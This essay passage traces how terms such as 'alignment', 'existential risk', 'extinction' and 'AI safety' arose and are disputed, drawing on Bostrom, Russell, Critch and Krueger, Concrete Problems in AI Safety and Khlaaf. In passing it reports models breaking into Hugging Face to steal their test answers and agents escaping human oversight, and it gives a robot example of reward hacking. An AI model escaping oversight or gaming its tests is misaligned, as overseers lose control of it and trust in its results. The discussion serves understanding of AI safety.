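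People disagree even about what counts as alignment research. Bensinger includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. A participant in the discussion of *Why "AI alignment" would better be renamed into "Artificial Intention research"* places it outside alignment, in the wider field of AI safety. Safety engineers object to treating the two fields as one for their own reasons, and some researchers now say "AI existential safety" when they mean the survival of humanity.

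### From computer scientists to companies

Russell was well placed to take the problem to computer scientists, since many of them had learned AI from his textbook. In his response to Lanier, he presented it as part of their ordinary work, comparing it to containment in nuclear fusion, which fusion researchers regard as part of their job rather than a criticism of it. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) reported that thousands of people had signed it. The passages Quanta quoted don't use the word "alignment", so the signatures are better evidence of support for the cause than for the name. But the magazine introduced Russell as wanting machines to "remain aligned with human values".

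Russell also argued that businesses had a reason to work on alignment, since a household robot or a self-driving car needs a fair grasp of what people want long before any machine is smarter than they are. On one of his slides, he wrote that value alignment is necessary even for "subintelligent" systems and added "strong economic incentives!" A reader of his response to Lanier saw a similar commercial opportunity for MIRI. The reader suggested that a firm that made its money from stock-trading programs able to rewrite themselves would pay to know that the programs would go on seeking a profit, even if the firm had no interest in the fate of humanity.

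Shah started a newsletter on AI alignment in April 2018, and a website for researchers took the name Alignment Forum in July. Wikipedia's editors changed "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020, and Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment Problem* appeared that October. OpenAI set up an alignment team, and DeepMind published papers on the subject. "Friendly AI" would have been an awkward name for a department in a software company. "Alignment" was a better fit, since a model that does what the customer wants is safer in one sense and also easier to sell. Researchers who feared extinction and managers who wanted a better product could both use the term without agreeing on which goal they were pursuing.

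Russell later moved from "alignment" to "provably beneficial AI". The subtitle of his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, is *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a return to the name that he and the institute had both disliked in 2014.

### Aligned with whom, and why build it?

"Aligned" is an incomplete description without saying what the AI is aligned with. Christiano's definition names an operator. In everyday use people leave this out, which makes being aligned sound like a good property of the AI alone.

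If the missing half is "human values", the next question is whose values. One critic points out that human values have led to war and slavery, and that people still make billions of animals suffer each year before killing them. Russell has often had to deny that he wants to load one moral code into every machine. He told the magazine Noema, in *Human-Compatible AI*, that no one he knows of in the field believes in a single universal set of values, and that trying to build one into a machine would be a dangerous folly. His machines would learn what different people prefer. This answers the charge that he would impose his own values, but it leaves open how a machine should weigh different people's conflicting preferences. Russell's slides describe humans as "nasty" and "heterogeneous", among other failings, and end with questions for the audience, including what exactly a company called "Values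 'R Us" would sell.

The word also doesn't address whether anyone should build the machine, since people can only align what they have or plan to have. Bensinger now thinks that alignment is too hard for humanity to rely on, and that people should "hit the brakes" on AI and seek international agreements to ban dangerous technology. His institute, which did the most to spread the term, has shifted its work accordingly and largely stopped working on alignment. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* tells donors that their money used to fund publications on alignment and has more recently funded work on governance and a book.

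A government that asks only how to align advanced AI has already assumed that somebody will build it, and AI companies have an obvious interest in that assumption. A person can still favour both alignment research and a ban, and there is no evidence that anyone chose the word "alignment" because it implies that AI will be built. In 2014 MIRI argued that the world would never agree not to build AGI and that technical work was therefore the best remaining hope. Muehlhauser said so openly when he reviewed the alternatives.

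### Alignment and the four cases

In the misuse case, the model that helps to make a weapon is aligned in Christiano's sense if the user is its operator, because it tries to do what the user wants. If the operator is the company, and the company has forbidden such help, the same behaviour is misaligned. Under Russell's definition, it is a failure whoever the operator is, because the victims' interests are human values too. It is also a failure in the product sense, in practice, because developers train their models to refuse such requests.

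The word fits the escape best. The models that broke into Hugging Face resemble the program that built a radio when its designers wanted an oscillator. They stole the answers to their own test, which no examiner wants, so it is hard to believe that they were trying to do as they were told and had misread the limits, as with the apples and oranges. But under the definition, whether they were misaligned depends on what they were trying to do, and an investigator who has only a record of their actions may be unable to tell.

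The definitions differ on whether bias in a tool that sorts job applications is an alignment problem. Soares and Fallenstein wrote about smarter-than-human systems, so the tool is outside their subject. Christiano thinks it becomes hard to speak of alignment when a system has very little ability. Russell's definition covers the tool, because he wanted machines of modest intelligence to respect human values too. Under the product sense, a company might test whether the tool's messages to applicants are courteous and never check whom it rejects. An intent-aligned tool would keep producing biased results if the employer were content with them.

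The dictator's AI, which "Friendly AI" ruled out, fully meets Christiano's definition of intent alignment, which covers only whether an AI is trying to do what its operator wants and expressly leaves out the problem of working out what is right. Russell would call the AI misaligned, because the opponents it finds and silences are human beings with values. MIRI's 2014 definition also excludes it, because its goals are not beneficial, but the 2016 wording, "aligned with the interests of the operators", includes it.

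## Existential risk and extinction

An engineer can work on alignment without any view of what the world would lose if the work failed. Nick Bostrom named that loss in *Existential Risks* (2002), twelve years before MIRI adopted the word "alignment". The paper distinguished disasters that would permanently end humanity's prospects from those, however terrible, that humanity could recover from. AI was one entry in a long list, and the paper gave it only a few paragraphs.

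### Scope and severity

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly each person would suffer. People can recover from an "endurable" harm or find ways to live with it. A "terminal" harm kills its victims or cripples them for good, so a life sentence in prison is terminal for the prisoner. Apart from the last box, the examples are his:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
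| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

In a 2002 paper, Nick Bostrom marked the last box in a grid of risks with an X and called the risks in it existential, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", his 2013 paper, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the "premature extinction" of such life, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential "for desirable future development". "Premature" excludes a civilisation that dies out after a very long history in which it did most of what it could. "Desirable" made explicit a value judgement that the 2002 paper had already relied on. The 2013 grid also measured how many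 generations a harm would affect, and Bostrom reserved "existential" for crushing harm to nearly everyone who would ever live.

"Global catastrophic risk" is a wider term for a threat of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. In a 2008 book with that title, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set no exact threshold, but they thought a disaster that killed ten million people would qualify.

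A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be an existential disaster even if humanity never died out. Bostrom imagined a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to make rebellion impossible, and so permanently limits what humanity can become. He classed such a regime as endurable if it fell after a decade, giving a "Nazi-style Reich" as an example, but added that this did not make it acceptable. The classification therefore depends on whether the regime would last forever, which nobody living under it could know.

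A pandemic that killed a billion people, about one in eight, would be a global catastrophe far deadlier than the Second World War. It would perhaps not be an existential one, because seven billion people would be left to rebuild. But civilisation might collapse and never recover, and Bostrom pointed out that earlier generations have already used much of the coal, oil and ore that is easiest to reach. He also wrote that for humankind as a whole the Black Death and the two world wars were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". That remark, though it sounds callous, follows from a definition that measures every disaster against the whole future.

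### A stake without a mechanism

Bostrom ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly end, roughly by how likely he thought them. He put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, just above a genetically engineered virus and well above an asteroid. These three risks have little in common except how much they could destroy, so calling AI an existential risk does not specify how the harm would come about or who should prevent it. The terms "friendly AI" and "alignment" at least point to a fault in a machine's goals. Bostrom's category of existential risk covers that fault, but it also covers the possibility that a small group of people controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and imposes its values on everyone else.

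This vagueness about causes made the label useful to philosophers and others who compare dangers. In 1984 the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between the first two. He thought the difference between the last two was much greater, because survivors could rebuild and civilisation might then last for a very long time. Bostrom drew his line between endurable and terminal risks in the same place.

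Donors who want to do as much good as possible with a fixed sum also need a way to compare pandemics with AI. By 2020, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were making large grants to established AI safety organisations. The grants aren't evidence that Bostrom's term persuaded anyone, and Open Philanthropy itself listed the work under "global catastrophic risks".

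The label also suits officials who keep a national risk register, a government's list of emergencies to prepare for. They already compare floods, epidemics and power failures by likelihood and impact, and they can add AI without first settling how it would cause a disaster. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report on diplomacy and governance, lists AI between engineered pandemics and global totalitarianism. It has no heading for the danger Bostrom ranked just above AI in 2002, which is that we are living in a computer simulation that somebody will switch off.

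A list of separate hazards can also mislead because it leaves out how they combine. *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter on policy, argues that focusing on discrete causes narrows the responses governments consider, because problems that look minor individually may also lead to an existential disaster. For example, a society with weak institutions might fail to contain a dangerous AI that a stronger society would have stopped.

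### Narrowing it to extinction

"Potential" is a difficult word for computer scientists because they like to agree on what they are measuring. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) restricted its subject to human extinction because extinction is relatively concrete and people broadly agree that it matters. In an interview about the paper, quoted at length in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), Andrew Critch said he expected much more argument about which futures are as bad as extinction than about what extinction is. He called those other futures "societal-scale risks" and didn't want the people working on them to split over whether to call them "existential".

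The meaning of extinction is also unclear in some cases. If all humans replaced themselves with digital copies of their own minds, people could disagree about whether humanity had died out. But that dispute is much smaller than one about everything humanity might become.

Most of the public first met the narrower term, "extinction", on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a charity in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta signed.

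The organisers wanted to make the subject respectable. Their preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an online announcement, expressed hope of moving the risk further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can hold in public without seeming extreme. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

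Hendrycks kept the statement short so that experts who disagreed on specifics could all sign it, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, which cites his interview with the New York Times. It includes no mechanism, probability or policy, so someone who feared bioweapons and someone who feared a rebellious machine could both sign it. Bova's (2023) *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* notes that Hendrycks did email journalists a list of pathways to disaster, which included bioweapons made with the help of AI.

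The 2023 Statement on AI Risk calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't compare their likelihoods, so a person could sign it while thinking nuclear war much more probable. The headline of the press release went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Newspaper readers understand "extinction" without the explanation that "existential" needs, but "extinction" doesn't cover a permanent dictatorship, which "existential risk" does.

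### Blunter names

Some researchers had meanwhile concluded that the softer names no longer conveyed what they meant. Critch recalled that from about 2015 people worried about extinction had used "AI safety" to mean preventing it. He called this a euphemism, though he wasn't sure it had been a mistake, because before 2018 it was hard to discuss bad outcomes from AI at all. By 2020 the usage was causing confusion. He had heard several people say that navigation for self-driving cars was "not really AI safety", even though the term, taken literally, includes it.

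Critch and Krueger used the term "existential safety". Krueger later explained in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that "AI existential safety" became popular as a way to fight the dilution of "AI safety". Krueger was a founding research director at AISI, where his fellow research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher.

The longer name did not keep a single meaning either. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, use it for preventing risks whose moral significance is comparable to that of extinction or greater. The Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with large-scale risks, went back to Bostrom's wording in its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023). The permanent dictatorship separates the definitions:

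| Who uses the term | What has to be at stake | Does a permanent world dictatorship count? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | Yes |
| Critch and Krueger | Human extinction | No |
| Burden and colleagues | Something morally comparable to extinction, or worse | Only if it is about as bad as extinction |
| Future of Life Institute | The same as for Bostrom | Yes |
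| Center for AI Safety, in its statement | Extinction | No |

Eliezer Yudkowsky promoted a cruder name, "AI notkilleveryoneism", which is hard to apply to other AI problems such as the safety of self-driving cars. A post on MIRI's website (MIRI, 2023) used it to describe a class of problem, with "alignment" in brackets for readers who didn't know the new word. Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that Yudkowsky wanted one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for getting banks' AI to make fair loans. Yudkowsky guessed that people who work on bias were broadening every term for anti-extinction work in order to stop that work, but the article contains no document or admission to support this.

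Few people outside Yudkowsky's circle have taken up "notkilleveryoneism". It is ugly and sounds like a joke, and some who share the worry avoid it because they aren't confident that an AI beyond human control would kill literally everyone. Critics often call people who hold the view "doomers". *Language and My Frustration Continue in Our RSI*, a forum post addressed to "AI-not-kill-everyone-ists", recommends that they talk instead about "value lock-in", a state in which nobody can change the values that determine the long-term future anymore. That term again covers a permanent dictatorship, and with it most of Bostrom's original idea.

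### The letter to the Senate

Campaigners still use "existential" in 2026, but more cautiously. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other organisations wrote to US Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer, warning that the leading AI models pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They used "existential" only this once and qualified it with "plausibly", but stated the catastrophic risk without that qualification.

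The signatories based their case on that summer's incidents involving AI agents and on whistleblowers' accounts. They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for the states to pass stronger laws. A senator could support all of this without believing that AI might end humanity. The wording also united an unusual group, with Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies signing alongside the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of MIRI. Near the end, the signatories said that safety rules for children's chatbots also deserved attention.

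"Existential safety" has also become a category for grading AI companies. It was one of six categories in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade in that category, a D+, and six companies failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported it as the industry's weakest category and used the term as an ordinary label, much like "data protection".

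### The charge of distraction

Many critics of the label work on AI ethics, in a community whose relations with AI safety researchers are so bad that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said the two "despise each other", as Häggström (2024) recalls in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. Their main objection has three steps:

1. Talk of existential risk draws attention to speculative futures.
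2. People have a limited amount of attention.
3. So they neglect the harm that AI is doing now.

How speculative the danger looks depends partly on the date. In 2020 Critch and Krueger wrote that AI systems then in use were too limited to pose existential risks. In 2026 the signatories of the Senate letter thought such a risk plausible, and they could cite agents that had escaped human oversight. These incidents are evidence that companies can lose control of their models, but much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, because an AI needs far less capability to break into a company than to overcome every human attempt to stop it.

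Bostrom had a more general answer to the demand for past examples. People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and wars by trial and error, but nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors, so the demand can never be met in time. He was right that waiting for proof would be foolish. But the same reasoning applies to every imaginable way the world could end, including the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. Anyone who uses it to defend work on AI also needs a reason to think that AI is a more likely threat than the others.

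A Senate committee or a minister has limited time for AI on any given day, but total attention can grow over several years, because someone drawn to AI by fear of extinction may stay to learn about hiring tools. At least one organisation founded to address large-scale risk covers both kinds of risk, since its *AI Safety Index* has nine indicators for current harms and four for existential safety.

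This reply only partly works for people who use the label. The signatories of 2023 asked for AI to be a priority, and anything that becomes a priority moves ahead of something else. Bostrom, too, wrote in 2002 to help people see where to focus their efforts. The Center for AI Safety partly answered the objection in its press release, which called it crucial to address the harm that AI was already doing. That sentence was not in the statement itself, which is what most newspapers printed.

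The last step of the argument, from limited attention to neglect, requires evidence that someone who would have worked on present harms or funded that work did something else instead. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the argument and found that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about immediate harms. Their subjects were members of the public, but the critics are at least as worried about legislators and donors.

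Definitions can affect which research gets funded even when opinions stay the same. Under the Future of Life Institute's definition, work to stop a tool that predicts reoffending from discriminating by race counts as existential safety research only if it is part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. A donor who followed this rule would fund very little ordinary research on bias. But that donor may never have meant to fund any, so the rule is evidence of a division of labour, but not yet evidence that money has been diverted from bias research. Critch and Krueger argued that bias research and existential safety research overlap, because fairness and accountability could become matters of survival once AI systems are powerful enough to affect the whole world.

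Some critics accuse AI companies of talking about extinction to keep regulators away from what their products do today. Three chief executives signed a one-sentence statement about extinction, but their signatures don't prove the accusation. Professors with no AI company to protect also signed it, and Meta's leaders, who had the same commercial interests, did not. Signing also committed the companies to little. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

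### What counts as potential

A philosophical objection to the label is that saying humanity has lost its "potential" requires a view about which futures would have been worth having. Bostrom admitted this. He described a class of disasters in which an advanced civilisation survives but achieves only a narrow part of what is desirable, and wrote that nobody can identify them without first knowing what is desirable.

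He hoped that people would use technology to become "posthuman", with abilities far beyond those of any present human, and he counted it as an existential disaster if humanity survived but permanently lost the chance to do so. A world of ten billion healthy and contented people who never changed in this way would therefore belong in the same category as extinction. He left open whether a good future must include as many as possible of the people now alive. If it must, reaching a posthuman future eighty years late would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone now alive would have died in the meantime. A religious traditionalist, or anyone who likes human beings roughly as they are, could reject both conclusions and still be very afraid of AI.

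People also disagree about how much those who don't yet exist should count. If only people now alive matter, human extinction is about eight times as bad as the pandemic that kills a billion. If all possible future people matter equally, it may be many millions of times as bad. Bostrom's sharp distinction between endurable and terminal risks makes most sense to people who lean towards the second view.

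The objection is much weaker against the central cases than against borderline ones. Few theories of value approve of a tyranny that lasts forever, and nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, including people who give no thought to distant generations. Critch and Krueger avoided most of this problem by dropping the word "potential", but that required leaving out eternal tyranny too. Anyone who wants a label that covers it has to accept some argument about what makes a future good.

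### Existential risk and the four cases

When someone misuses an AI to make a weapon, whether the term "existential risk" applies depends on how destructive the weapon is. Bostrom feared that a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" would make a doomsday virus, and an AI that helped such a person would pose an existential risk even if nothing were wrong with its own goals. If the same AI helped someone make a bomb that killed two hundred people, the term would not apply, though the AI's behaviour might be identical.

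The models that broke into Hugging Face stole the answers to a test. On Bostrom's grid this is a local, endurable harm. People who use the label treat the break-in as a warning about what a more capable model could do, and the Senate letter cites such incidents as warnings too. The label doesn't help anyone work out how to stop the next break-in, because it would apply equally well to an asteroid.

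The biased hiring tool is at the far end of the grid from existential risk. The harm to each person it turns away is personal and endurable, in the same box as a stolen car, and it stays endurable even if a million employers use the tool. The label excludes this harm by design, and more completely than any of the others.

Bostrom's definition covers the dictator's obedient AI only if the dictator rules the whole world and can never be removed. He described almost exactly this case in 2002, with a small group controlling the first superintelligence. A dictator who ruled one country until he died would not meet the definition, even if he murdered thousands of opponents. "Extinction" and "notkilleveryoneism" exclude the case at any scale, because a dictator needs living people to rule. The people who chose these narrower terms wanted to be clear, but they dropped the only part of Bostrom's definition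 that covered an AI doing exactly what its owner asks.

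## AI safety

"AI safety" is the broadest of the six labels, so Critch and Yudkowsky both looked for a narrower one. A charity worried about human extinction, a government institute that tests models and a team that stops a chatbot from insulting customers can all say they work on AI safety. The word "safety" also has an authority that "alignment" lacks, because people already trust it in aviation and nuclear power, and several groups have tried to claim it.

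### Safe agents and safety engineering

Some computer scientists wanted to make AI "safe" before the Singularity Institute existed. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) of the University of Washington asked how to stop a machine from doing damage while it follows orders. They took their title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, but their examples were more mundane than his. In one, a software agent told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway.

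"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)", a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, gave "safe" an exact meaning. The user writes constraints of the form dont-disturb(C), where C is a condition such as "this file still exists or there is a copy on tape". A plan is safe if no step makes C false when C was true at the start. Before adding an action to its plan, the agent checks whether the action would break a constraint. If it would, the agent looks for a way to avoid this, such as copying the file to tape first. If it finds none, it refuses the action, even if a human ordered it, because the constraints take priority over orders.

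The scheme assumed an agent that knew everything about its world and was the only thing changing it. Weld and Etzioni ended their paper with many open questions, including how "agent safety" related to software safety, which was already a branch of engineering. A safety engineer raised the same question much more bluntly almost thirty years later.

The University of Louisville's *Q&A* (2024) credits Roman Yampolskiy, a professor there, with coining "AI safety" in 2011. The university has an interest in making that claim, but he did propose a new field under the slightly longer name in the title of his paper, *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*. He argued for a science of safety engineering instead of "machine ethics", the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions. He also challenged researchers to develop systems that could prove they were safe even while improving themselves.

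MIRI was using the term "AI safety engineering" by August 2014. In a post that month, MIRI (2014) gave reasons to doubt that making a general intelligence safe was just an extension of making ordinary AI safe. The paper that did most to establish the shorter term "AI safety" took nearly the opposite approach.

### The cleaning robot

The six researchers behind that paper worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and one of them, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant cases where a designer has some task in mind and the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. They illustrated five kinds with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

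| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to the mess |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision, if it earns its reward for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a lost phone with the candy wrappers, because it can't ask people about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet to see what happens |
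| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning materials in an office |

In the first problem, the designer can't list every vase in advance, so they might penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, based on how far the office is from its starting state. But then the robot would also resist changes that other people make. The designer could instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That is better, but a robot carrying a heavy box can do harm by suddenly doing nothing. A third idea is to penalise the robot for having influence, but one standard measure of influence counts a button that cuts off the power to a million houses as a single bit, the smallest possible choice.

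The paper described a flaw in each proposal that a graduate student could try to fix, and it suggested experiments. It also connected the subject to work on robustness and on learning without dangerous trial and error, which machine-learning researchers already respected. These researchers could contribute without holding any opinion about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought that starting from extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

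Some people who feared extinction have since described the broadening of "AI safety" in these years as an attempt to make their concern respectable. But the paper mentioned that concern openly. It named MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute as groups working on the long-term problem, and predicted that the accidents it described would matter more as AI became more capable.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorted accidents by where in the technical design something had gone wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) applied three of those categories to real failures. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at a phone. Supervision was possible, because Uber had a system that let managers check on its drivers afterwards, but the managers rarely used it. The American crash investigators blamed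 an "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car at any time but had come to rely on it too much.

The third case was a cancer-treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million. Privacy law kept patients' records from the developers, so they used medical guidelines and journal articles instead. When a 55-patient trial of a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer, the system could not learn from so few cases.

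Raji and Dobbe chose these examples, so the examples don't show how often the technical categories fall short. The two crash findings are still strong evidence, because they came from official investigators who had no stake in how anyone defined AI safety. An engineer who had read only about the cleaning robot would probably have looked for the fault in the car.

### The field next door

Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness and abuse as related problems and strongly supported work on them, but did not cover them in their paper. Other researchers were building the field of AI ethics around those subjects at the same time. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s. AI ethics researchers focused on principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability, paid special attention to the people AI systems affect,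 and held their own conferences.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers still mostly work separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the relative sizes of the fields. If people chose partners at random, about half of all collaborations would be internal if the fields were the same size, but 82% would be if nine in ten researchers belonged to one field. The paper has better evidence in its finding that researchers in different fields were further apart in the network of co-authors than those in the same field, and that removing a few well-connected people made the separation much worse.

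Specialists in any subject tend to write with one another, usually without objection. In AI safety, people object because the field's name affects who is asked for advice. A minister who wants advice on AI safety will send for AI safety experts, and if the term means protection from future superintelligence, someone who has spent ten years on discriminatory software isn't one. In the sociologists' terms, the two fields are competing to own the problem. Yudkowsky made the same complaint from the other side when he expressed suspicion of people who work on bias.

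Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, cited in the 2026 paper, found that researchers have responded to the split in different ways. Some openly confront the other field, some ignore it, some coexist with it but work separately, and some try to connect the two.

### Any harm at all

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition, which they call the Safety Conception, covers both biased hiring tools and lethal superintelligences, and it is the most ambitious attempt to bridge both kinds of concern. They expect that many researchers would agree with it if asked, but argue that these researchers use the term differently in practice. They object to two habits in this usage.

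Some writers reserve "AI safety" for catastrophes that future systems might cause. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) introduces the field as concerned with the long-term risks of AGI, although it then goes through the problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and illustrates the first with the same example of a cleaning robot and a vase. Other writers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and count work as AI safety only if it uses engineers' methods.

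Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a good definition should explain why the work people already call AI safety belongs together. Most technical research in the field consists of experiments on existing models, and a method for seeing inside a model is useful against both minor harms, such as insults, and catastrophes, such as coups. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text they learned from. A definition limited to catastrophes would separate research that belongs together, and one limited to engineering would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power, as well as proposals to license large training runs.

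They also think a good definition should help to reduce harm, and to show this they compare three imaginary research communities. In the first, people choose projects and advisers purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. In the second, people consider only future catastrophes, and in the third, only engineering. The first community does best because the other two ignore some useful projects. In practice, they want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and they want researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same places.

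They anticipate the objection that catastrophes would get less attention. They reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that other work would prevent more.

This reply is too quick. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's first community does best because they define it as choosing well, but real funders are swayed by fashion and by results they can measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess, which is a reason to expect it to crowd out work on rare disasters that nobody has yet seen. A fund reserved for those disasters might then prevent more harm than open competition would. Their argument about who should advise governments is more convincing, because listening to one kind of expert doesn't stop a minister from listening to the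 other.

A shared aim may also not be enough to make a single field. Heart surgeons and epidemiologists both try to keep people alive, but they go to different conferences because they need to know different things. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition also covers less of AI ethics than it seems to. They accept that questions about power, legitimacy and justice mostly fall outside it because they aren't naturally about reducing harm. Only part of the work on whether a company has any right to sort job applicants by machine would count as AI safety.

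### What engineers mean by safety

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, makes the opposite complaint, that AI researchers ignored the existing definition of "safety". She wrote *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) for Trail of Bits, a computer security firm. The paper is dated 7 March 2023, before Harding and Kirk-Giannini's defence of a broad definition, though it reached a public research archive only in June 2026.

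In system safety, the discipline that deals with aircraft and reactors, safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings. This includes harm that it does while working exactly as intended. Khlaaf therefore objects to treating alignment as a kind of safety. Whether an AI does what people want is a matter of meeting requirements, and engineers ask about safety separately. She gives the example of a self-driving car:

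| Kind of requirement | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Get into the correct lane for an approaching turn |
| Safety requirement | Not cross into a lane if that would force anyone travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared |

A car could meet the first requirement and still cause a crash. To find requirements of the second kind, engineers identify hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, and rate each by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. Khlaaf shows that this also works for bias, using the example of a language model whose answers systematically favour some groups over others. She rates this hazard "critical" in severity, with a likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows that an engineering definition need not exclude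 the concerns of AI ethics.

Engineers assess a system for a particular use, but Khlaaf admits that nobody can list the hazards of a general-purpose model that people might use for anything. She proposes that AI developers define limits on use, as makers of self-driving cars do when they specify the roads, speeds and weather a car is designed for. This would make assessment possible, but companies sell general-purpose models because the models have no such limits.

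In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), both of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, call the new usage "safety revisionism". Their main complaint is that AI companies use the vocabulary of safety without applying its thresholds, and they are most concerned about military AI.

A threshold is the maximum acceptable risk. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power, proposed that a power plant should expose people to a risk of at most 100 deaths per million people a year. Engineers also grade protective equipment by how often it may fail when someone needs it. The lowest grade may fail between 1% and 10% of the time, and the highest between 0.001% and 0.01%. AI companies promise that their models won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but Khlaaf and Myers West reply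 that nobody has said what counts as one or how small the chance has to be.

They make a similar point about the "safety case", which in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A public decision about risk sets the target first, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. They say that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this by deriving a target from the safety case. The public learns very little when a company reports that it has met a target it set itself. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should measure risks and let others decide which to accept.

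This criticism of missing thresholds is hard to answer, but the charge of co-option needs more support. Khlaaf and Myers West write that the old principles have been weakened "purposely or inadvertently", and they cite no document in which a company says it uses the word "safety" to escape the old standards. AI companies also inherited the term "AI safety" from researchers like Yampolskiy, who used it before most of those companies existed.

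They are also weak on AI that acts on its own, which they call speculative. That became harder to defend after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of such a machine, because a reactor doesn't try to escape its containment. But the break-in also supports the engineers, since anyone who builds a containment vessel for a reactor has to state in advance how often it may fail.

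### Safetywashing

If "AI safety" has no fixed threshold, a company can present almost any improvement as progress on it. Critics had already accused firms of "ethics washing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* remarks that in policy and industry the label "ethical" is not much more than the new "green". The equivalent term for safety, "safetywashing", means presenting research that makes AI more capable as research that makes it safer.

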